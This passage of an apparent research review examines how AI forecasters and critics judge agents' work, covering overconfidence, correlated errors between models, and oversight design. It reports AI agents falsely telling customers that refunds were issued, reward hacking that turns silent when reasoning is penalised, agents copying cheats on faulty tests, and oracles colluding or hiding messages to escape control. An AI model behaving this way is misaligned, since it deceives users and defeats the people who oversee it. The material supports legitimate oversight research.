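| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.51 |
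| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.26 |

(Kaddour and colleagues give no interval for two of the Gemini scores.)

All three models greatly overestimated their chances. Of the forecasts for failed attempts, 62% gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%. Every row of the table has a higher Brier loss than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

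Forecasts usually fell as the work went on, in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but they fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate, then rose back to 61% after the work was done. Only Gemini got better at telling successes from failures, with its discrimination score rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

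Other researchers have found the same optimism. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports that agents doing business tasks almost always claimed success, whether their solution was good, mediocre or wrong. Programming errors produce immediate error messages, but breaches of company policy usually don't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three gave figures above the actual success rate. It concludes that such figures can help rank cases but must be recalibrated before they can be used as probabilities. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested have since been replaced by newer ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

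### The effect of asking for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a forecast from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most attempts fail, any instruction that lowers every forecast will improve calibration, even if the forecaster learned nothing about the patch. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether forecasts fell further for failures than for successes. GPT's fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so the search added almost no information. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts with a fitted curve improved calibration far more, cutting the error to 0.01. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These gaps suggest that both models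 found real faults, but neither gap is statistically significant.

In one case, a one-line patch failed to make a library website return a new identifier. The ordinary forecaster had given the patch an 85% chance of working. The forecaster that looked for bugs had given it 25%, because it traced the code further and found that a later function would still drop the identifier.

Agreement between models was also a poor sign that their predictions were correct. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. A developer who accepted work whenever several forecasters were optimistic would have accepted a lot of broken code.

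Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the optimism came from models favouring their own work. GPT and Gemini each judged patches by both models, with a sample of only 25. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, as one would expect if those patches were better, and GPT did succeed more often in the main experiment. All four averages were too high, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. The test did not include Claude.

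### Why the forecaster without the patch may do better

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary forecasts made afterwards, even though the later forecaster had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws the forecaster's attention to how plausible it looks, while a forecaster without a patch has to think about how hard the task is.

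In the paper's example, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The forecaster that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because success depended on knowing the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. The one that saw the patch gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. If this explanation is right, instructions to look for bugs should help by directing attention away from how the patch looks. These instructions improved discrimination for Claude and Gemini but made it slightly worse for GPT.

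The evidence for any advantage is weak. The differences are 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, and where Kaddour and colleagues give intervals, they overlap heavily. All three differences are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in eight even if the experiments were independent, and they used the same 100 tasks. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. The results better support the conclusion that seeing the patch helped much less than one would expect.

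Forecasting before the work starts helps separation because the actor can't influence the forecast by making a bad patch look good. But such a forecast can't detect mistakes in a particular patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest using early forecasts to decide which tasks to give an agent, and a search for bugs to decide whether to accept the result.

### Simulating an action before taking it

Checking finished work is too late if the agent has already submitted an order or deleted an account. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, an agent that predicts the result of each action before choosing one. It repeats four steps:

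1. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a search box, and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. A *world model*, here another call to a language model, describes how the page would change after each action.
3. A scorer rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and averages several such ratings.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, then looks at the real page.

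WebDreamer is a planner that describes in words what would happen after each proposed action, so its descriptions are conditional forecasts. On 100 tasks on live websites, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. On a benchmark of copied websites, the rates were 23.6% and 17.6%. An agent that tried different paths on the copied sites, resetting the site each time, succeeded 26.2% of the time, but it took four to five times as long as WebDreamer, and real sites such as shops can't be reset. Scoring the proposed actions without simulating them kept only a small part of WebDreamer's gain.

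Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one ahead. The model tended to generate helpful actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every path began to look promising.

Later systems extended the method. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) proposes five actions, generates an image of the screen each would produce, and lets the agent pick the action that best fits its goal. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) simulates a sequence of tool calls and revises the plan before executing any of it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes world models that work as verifiers, which screen or rewrite an action the agent has proposed.

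More recent experiments suggest that the quality of the predictions matters less than the ability to judge them. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the world model's predictions with the actual results of each action. They saved the state of a virtual computer, carried out each candidate action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. An agent that had a tutorial for its task succeeded 57.4% of the time without these screenshots and at most 58.0% with them. Without tutorials, real screenshots from two steps ahead raised success from 47.4% to 50.6%, while adding WebDreamer's predictions to the same agent brought no gain.

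Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 2,116 failures among agents that could see the true future. The most common problem was that the agent misjudged whether the task was finished, so the critic often chose to stop too early. The critic also repeated actions that had already failed. These models all came from one family and had not been trained to judge simulated futures, so better critics may gain more from seeing the future. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whether to try an action in an exact copy of a game or a simulated room. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did worse on average when they had access to it.

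Gu and colleagues had found that simulating actions helped much more than scoring them directly, but their scorer wasn't trained for the task. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer to rank phone actions by whether they matched the action in a recorded demonstration. Adding predicted screens to the scorer's input changed its discrimination score by less than 0.001. On 116 phone tasks, agents that used the trained scorer succeeded more often than agents that used simulation, with every model tested. On a set of simple web tasks, the result depended on the model. With the smaller model, the success rate was 38.9% with simulation and 32.0% with the trained scorer. Both comparisons were between a trained scorer and an untrained one, so they don't isolate the value of the predictions.

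### Correcting mistakes is different from removing a motive

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) distinguishes between planning, which may help an agent complete a task, and verification, which may reduce how often a wrong result passes as complete. The critics in these experiments verify results, which helps when the actor is too optimistic or has missed something. Whether the actor or the critic has an incentive to change the outcome depends on their training.

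Anthropic's scaffold doesn't update any weights, so the evaluator's verdicts can't train the generator, but they can still steer it within a run. In an earlier web design experiment, the generator and evaluator both had the grading criteria in their instructions. A phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the results look more alike. Scores generally rose from one version to the next, yet Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

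The pressure is stronger when a critic's scores decide which version of the actor is kept. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), a separate, adversarial evaluator scores a worker agent whose scaffold is being optimized. The worker may learn to avoid faults in general, or only the faults the evaluator can detect. A critic can fail under this pressure, as Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector did when it missed much of the tampering by an agent trained against it.

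The critic's training also matters. Gu and colleagues trained a small world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million page changes recorded by a program that clicked around the web largely at random. They chose between versions by testing the world model separately, without running the whole agent each time. Neither the training nor the selection rewarded the model for steering an agent towards pages that are easy to predict.

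In the 2026 paper *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, one model produces each action together with its confidence that the whole task will succeed. This is closer to the single-agent design that separation is meant to replace. If developers rewarded the model's actions based on how accurate its confidence was, it could gain by failing on purpose, as the migration agent could.

A critic can also change the outcome through its tools. In one of Zhang and colleagues' self-checking runs, an agent tested a website by publishing test content to it and left the content there. As a result, it failed a task that it passed without the extra check. This was an accident, but a critic with a stake in the result could interfere on purpose. Zhang and colleagues' separate critics had no permission to modify the work, and Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters could only read it.

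Even a critic that can only write comments affects the outcome, because the actor is supposed to act on its comments. Suppose a critic finds a fault in the plan for the software migration. The migration has a 10% chance of success if nobody repairs the fault, and a 60% chance if the critic reports it. If developers train the critic by the Brier loss on the final result, the critic has an expected loss of 0.24 if it reports the fault and forecasts 60%, and 0.09 if it keeps quiet and forecasts 10%. The training therefore favors keeping quiet, even though this makes the migration more likely to fail.

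Developers can avoid this by scoring the forecast on a saved copy of the work as the critic first saw it. The critic's expected loss is then 0.09 whether or not it reports the fault, so reporting it doesn't worsen the critic's score. This requires running the unrepaired version where it can't do harm, which is easy for a patch with automatic tests and much harder for a migration that depends on live customer data.

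## How shared weights weaken the separation

Anthropic's scaffold uses Claude to judge what Claude has built, and each forecaster that Kaddour and colleagues tested ran on the same model as the agent it judged. Sharing a model is convenient and doesn't by itself create an incentive to make forecasts come true. But a critic is useful only if it notices what the actor missed, and a critic with the actor's weights has learned the same things from the same data, so it may miss the same problems. A model may also treat its own work differently from the work of others. If developers keep training the shared weights, a change meant for one role can also alter the other.

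### When the critic makes the same mistakes

Suppose an actor gets 20% of its tasks wrong, and a critic misses 20% of errors, regardless of their source. Then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks end in an undetected error. If the critic shares the actor's weights and misses 60% of the actor's errors, the share is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. A developer who had tested this critic only on errors from other sources might still expect 4%. Adding two more copies of the critic would bring the share back to about 4% if the copies missed errors independently, but it would stay at 12% if they all missed the same ones.

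*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

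Even unrelated models would agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company and, on the second leaderboard, between models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

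The 60% that Kim and colleagues found is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not the share of errors a critic misses. A critic that answers each question itself and approves the actor's answer if the two match will miss an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the critic errs on 20% of questions, regardless of which ones the actor gets wrong, it approves 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the actor's errors. If the two tend to fail on the same questions, so that the critic errs on half of those the actor gets wrong, it approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

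Kim and colleagues tried a judge of this sort, using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they counted shared mistakes as correct answers. They underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong. A critic weaker than the actor may therefore reject some of the actor's best work.

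Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that read written answers. They first measured how alike two models are with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is what that probability would be for two independent models with the same accuracies. The correction matters because good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

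Nine models acting as judges graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

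The models in both papers are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued, the best available critics make more of the same mistakes as the best actors than these figures suggest.

### How training one role changes the other

In an actor-critic network with a common trunk, each update moves the trunk's weights θ against the combined gradient

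∇L_actor(θ) + c · ∇L_critic(θ),

where L is each role's loss and the developers choose c. A toy case with a single shared weight shows the effect. Let the actor's loss be (θ − 1)² and the critic's (θ − 3)². Trained alone, the actor would settle at θ = 1 with a loss of 0. Trained together with c = 0.5, the two settle at θ = (1 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 ≈ 1.67, and the actor's loss is 0.44. Nothing rewarded the actor for this change, which happened only because the critic needed a different value.

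Real networks have many weights and can often learn features that suit both roles. Sharing can help when something learned for forecasting is also useful for acting. But some features help one role and harm the other, which is why designers of actor-critic systems sometimes use two networks. Keeping a shared trunk but blocking one head's gradients from reaching it also avoids the conflict, but that head must then use features learned for the other role.

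When one language model both forecasts and acts under different prompts, the two roles share all of its weights, including those in the layers that produce its output. Training the model to keep working on a migration after an error message might also make its forecasts of whether migrations will succeed more optimistic. Neither the training data nor the score would involve forecasts, so developers would have to test for this spillover directly.

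*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The same model produced both the reasoning and the solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

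If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty therefore changed the model's disclosure much more than its behavior. Developers use a model's written reasoning to forecast its actions, and here that reasoning became less reliable while appearing to improve.

In a comparable Google run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The same weights wrote the reasoning and the solutions in both runs, so sharing weights was not enough to make the model less open. It became less open in the other run because the scoring process could see its reasoning. Two small runs can't rule out slower spillover in longer training, but they suggest that keeping the scores separate still gives considerable protection when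 developers must use one model for both jobs. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers can stop spillover completely by copying the model before training and using the frozen copy as the critic. However, the copy starts with all of the actor's errors, and a critic is useful only if it differs from the actor. This similarity isn't a problem for Hudson's training against a detached copy, which works because the two forecasts are the same.

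### Does a model favour its own work?

Language models tend to rate their own text more highly than other models' text, according to earlier work that Goel and colleagues cite. This tendency is called *self-preference*. Some public leaderboards deal with it by leaving the judge out of the ranking. The results from the nine judges suggest that this isn't enough, because judges also favour models similar to themselves.

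A judge might favour its own work because it recognises the style, or because it makes the same errors and so misses them. The judges in Kim and colleagues' experiment could not recognise a style because they never read any model's work. The experiment only compared their answers with those of other models. Some of them still substantially inflated the accuracy of models from their own company. Shared errors can therefore produce what looks like favouritism without any recognition.

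This doesn't rule out recognition as an additional cause. But it limits what developers can gain by hiding who wrote a piece of work, or by having another model rephrase it before the critic sees it, because the mistakes remain even after rephrasing disguises the style.

### The same error from a user and from the model

A model may also fail to correct its own error even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. The harder cases were mathematics problems with mistakes in the working, including mistakes that language models had actually made.

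Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when it has to correct its own error instead of a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but only 20% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The weights, the question and the error were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the context.

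Further experiments support this. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a user's error from the model's own. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user errors made two small models correct themselves more often. The blind spot probably comes from the training data, since typical collections of example conversations contain almost no cases of a writer noticing a mistake and fixing it. Training one model on 5,306 examples of step-by-step reasoning, which often include such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

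Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some showed the reverse effect. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents, most of which use reasoning models.

Tsui's results for natural errors, which the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, are more relevant to a critic that shares the actor's weights. When Tsui presented the same errors as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Changing the context therefore let the models catch some errors that they had the knowledge to fix. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, or they may have had it and not used it.

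A scaffold that sends an actor's work to a fresh copy of the same model changes the context similarly, and Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may reduce the blind spot this way. A real critic has further advantages because it is instructed to look for faults and may be able to run the program, whereas Tsui's models were given only the error.

### A test with 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a change of context with a change of model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each text, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude reviewed the texts in several ways, including in the conversation where it had written them and in a fresh session. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed them,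 making 900 reviews in total.

Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference too small to be significant. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7%.

The fresh session also made little difference to which errors Claude found. Song measured overlap as the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. Overlap averaged 52% between two fresh-session reviews by Claude, and 60% between a fresh-session review and one in the original conversation. It was 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and Gemini Flash. Weights therefore seem to matter more than context here, although overlap can also be lower simply because one review finds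 more errors than the other.

Different instructions may explain why this result seems to conflict with Tsui's, in which context explained the whole difference. Song always explicitly asked the reviewers to find errors, even in the original conversation, whereas Tsui's models had to interrupt their own answers without being asked. Asking a model to review the work may remove most of the handicap that Tsui measured, leaving the errors that the model would miss in any context.

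The table gives the number of planted errors found when Claude and GPT-5.4 received the same instructions, each in a fresh session.

| Reviews | Errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

After a first review by Claude, a second review by Claude found 8 more errors, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. The difference is statistically significant. But GPT-5.4 also found more errors than Claude when each reviewed alone, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. In the texts for which all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while one review by each model found 82. That difference is not significant, so Song's experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using a different model and how much from using a more capable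 one.

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Together they missed 65 of the 150, but would have missed only about 54 if their misses had been independent. Some errors are probably hard for any current model to find, and adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Two features of the experiment could bias the comparison in opposite directions. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions. A twin should do worst on mistakes that Claude made unknowingly, so the experiment may understate the value of using a different model. But a program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions. Twenty of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's correct findings.

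The pairs in the table were also among the best combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. When Song repeated the comparison on published data from older models on another benchmark, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

### What a different model buys

The clearest benefit of a second model is that it detects different things. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 scored higher on Song's tutorials (40.7% to Claude's 24.5%), while Claude scored higher on code (40.7% to GPT-5.4's 29.8%). Song did not test these differences for significance, but a developer choosing a critic could reasonably check its results on each type of work separately.

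A model can also learn more from a teacher that is less like it. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 sets of tasks. The strong models gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike, presumably because the weaker one then knew more that the stronger one didn't. An actor may likewise learn more from the judgments of a critic that is less like it, although the experiments did not involve agents.

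Using a different model as the critic helps little if that model is weak. Gemini Flash, given the same instructions as Claude, scored 27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed to such gaps about 9% of the GPT and Gemini findings that matched no planted error. Most of these were false reports that some feature or tool did not exist, probably because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. An actor that acted on such a report would remove something that worked.

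Using a critic with different weights does not remove an incentive that comes from a shared reward. It also does not help when both models have learned the same false fact from the internet, because the critic will then approve the error. In these cases, a test result is better evidence, as long as neither model's beliefs determine what counts as passing.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. For a critic, this means measuring how many of the actor's own errors it misses, because developers can't tell the 4% from the 12% in the opening example by looking at the critic's record on errors from other sources. Developers can have people or reliable tests check a random sample of the work the critic approved, and repeat this whenever either model changes.

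## What forecaster and actor can pass to each other

A forecaster with its own weights and its own score still has to pass information to the actor, and it usually depends on the actor for information about the actor's work. Messages in either direction can undermine the separation. A forecast can influence what its reader does, and an actor that reports on its own work controls much of the evidence about that work. Agents that share a record of their work can also copy each other's cheating.

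### A short list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the *low-bandwidth oracle* alongside the counterfactual oracle. People read every answer it gives, but it can only choose from a fixed list. The designers exclude any answer that might persuade a reader to release the oracle, for example by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no.

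The scaffold can also limit how much information a probability carries by rounding it. A forecast rounded to the nearest 10% has 11 possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits. A forecast with six decimal places has about a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and the forecaster could hide a message in the last few digits with almost no loss of accuracy.

The oracle's reward must also depend on only one answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could split a dangerous message across several answers, each harmless on its own.

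A short answer can still change the outcome. A single "no" may be enough to make a company cancel its software migration. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore limit the questions as well as the answers. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list L, and call a question *top answer preserving* if

argmax 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(o′)],

where R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, and both sides search over every o′ in L. The left side finds the best answer if the oracle in fact says nothing. The right side finds the best answer once people have read it and reacted. If the two agree, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

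In one of their examples, an oracle must name the company whose shares will do best next week. Its reward falls evenly from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. Suppose that without an answer, company A's shares would rise by 5%, B's by 4% and C's by 1%. If being named adds half a percentage point to a company's rise, A is still the only answer that earns the full reward, so the condition holds. If it adds two points, naming B lifts B to 6%, ahead of A's 5%, so A and B both earn the full reward. If it adds five points, every answer earns the full reward, because whichever company the oracle names will do best.

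Many planning questions fail this test, because naming a plan decides whether anyone tries it. For choosing among research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle names and one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The random project gives people a baseline, but they have to pay for it.

### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

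If the designers trust only messages of up to 5 bits, each answer can take one of 32 values. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so they might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They have checked all 32 messages, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and one of those pairs might persuade people to release both oracles.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they run the second. If people can check only the complete answer, neither oracle has been rewarded when they read the combined message, so both could gain from a dangerous one.

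Whether the oracles collude depends partly on what each can see. Suppose each expects a reward of 0.8 if both are honest, 1 if they complete the dangerous message, and 0 if one sends half the message and the other answers honestly. If the second oracle sees that the first has sent its half, it does best by completing the message. The first oracle can foresee this, so it sends its half. If neither can see the other's answer, an oracle that expects the other to be honest does better by being honest too.

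That protection fails if the oracles treat their choices as linked, as copies of one model might. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong warns that such oracles could assemble a dangerous message without communicating. Counterfactual oracles could cooperate too, hiding their messages in the least significant part of their answers. According to the discussion under the post, building only one oracle doesn't help unless it is sure it is the only one.

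### The actor writes the evidence

The actor also passes information to the forecaster or critic, often as a transcript of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A program judged success by the final state of the environment rather than by what the agent said. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had done something it had not, such as issuing a refund.

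Advani had five language models judge a sample of these conversations, using five different sets of instructions. No combination had a discrimination score above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, even with the full task specification. The models were more likely to rate the agent as having finished if it used confident closing language, whether or not it actually had.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the real outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But it relies on the words that agents currently use. An actor trained to avoid its warnings could learn to use different words, much as Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to tamper without triggering a detector.

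False claims of success made up only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, although Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

### One agent and three evaluators

A better judge might overcome the problem by reading the actor's work more critically. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors and calculated sign-ups from four properties of the site, including page size and the number of steps. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not reach this program or its records.

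In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The scaffold undid rejected changes. Park and Choi kept the agent the same and compared three evaluators:

- The *self-report* evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why.
- The *judge*, a stronger model than the agent, read the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
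- The *outcome* evaluator read the simulated sign-ups and accepted a change only if they rose.

Each evaluator took part in three runs of six cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but there was none in 56% of them. The sign-up figures in the table are averages over the three runs, which started from an average of 33.3.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted without improvement | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
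|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The outcome evaluator's zeros follow from its rule, so the judge's errors are more informative. Of the changes the judge accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. In one cycle it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean design, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could calculate the page's size from the files, but the files didn't show how much size mattered to the simulated visitors.

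In a control task, the agent had to meet five stated requirements, such as including an email field and having exactly three steps. Every evaluator knew the requirements and could check them in the files, much as Anthropic's evaluator checks work against agreed criteria. The same judge made no errors on this task, but half of the changes the self-report evaluator accepted still brought no progress. A critical reader was therefore enough when success could be checked in the work itself.

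The experiment is small, and the size of the judge's disadvantage depends on how Park and Choi designed the simulated visitors. One of the judge's three rejections that were counted as mistakes was arguably right. The agent had removed a step that verified email addresses, which raised sign-ups by 7, and the judge objected that this would only add unverified accounts. An evaluator that measures only a narrow outcome, such as sign-ups, can approve a bad change. Real sign-ups also come in slowly and vary by chance, so a rule that accepts only visible gains would reject some good changes.

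Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether the outcome evaluator had accepted each change, without the sign-up figures. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 with full feedback, so the accept-or-reject signal was nearly as useful as the figures, at least over three short runs. It also reveals less about how the score works. Park and Choi warn that an agent could eventually reconstruct the scoring from the figures.

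### How a cheat spreads through a shared record

When several agents work together, a critic's verdict may reach agents other than the one it judged. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

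In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of these agents cheated, although the record was still empty. The sentence explaining the labels apparently caused the increase. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

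When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Many agents still cheated after the cheat was rejected. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

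Vaid suggests that when a cheat is accepted, other agents learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat shows them that it isn't allowed, but they can all still read the working code. This matters especially in these experiments, because no honest solution could pass. Deleting rejected code from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat was labeled "accepted" in the record. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted". If a critic approves work first and corrects itself later, the correction may therefore come too late.

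Limiting what one agent passes to the next also reduced cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

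Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

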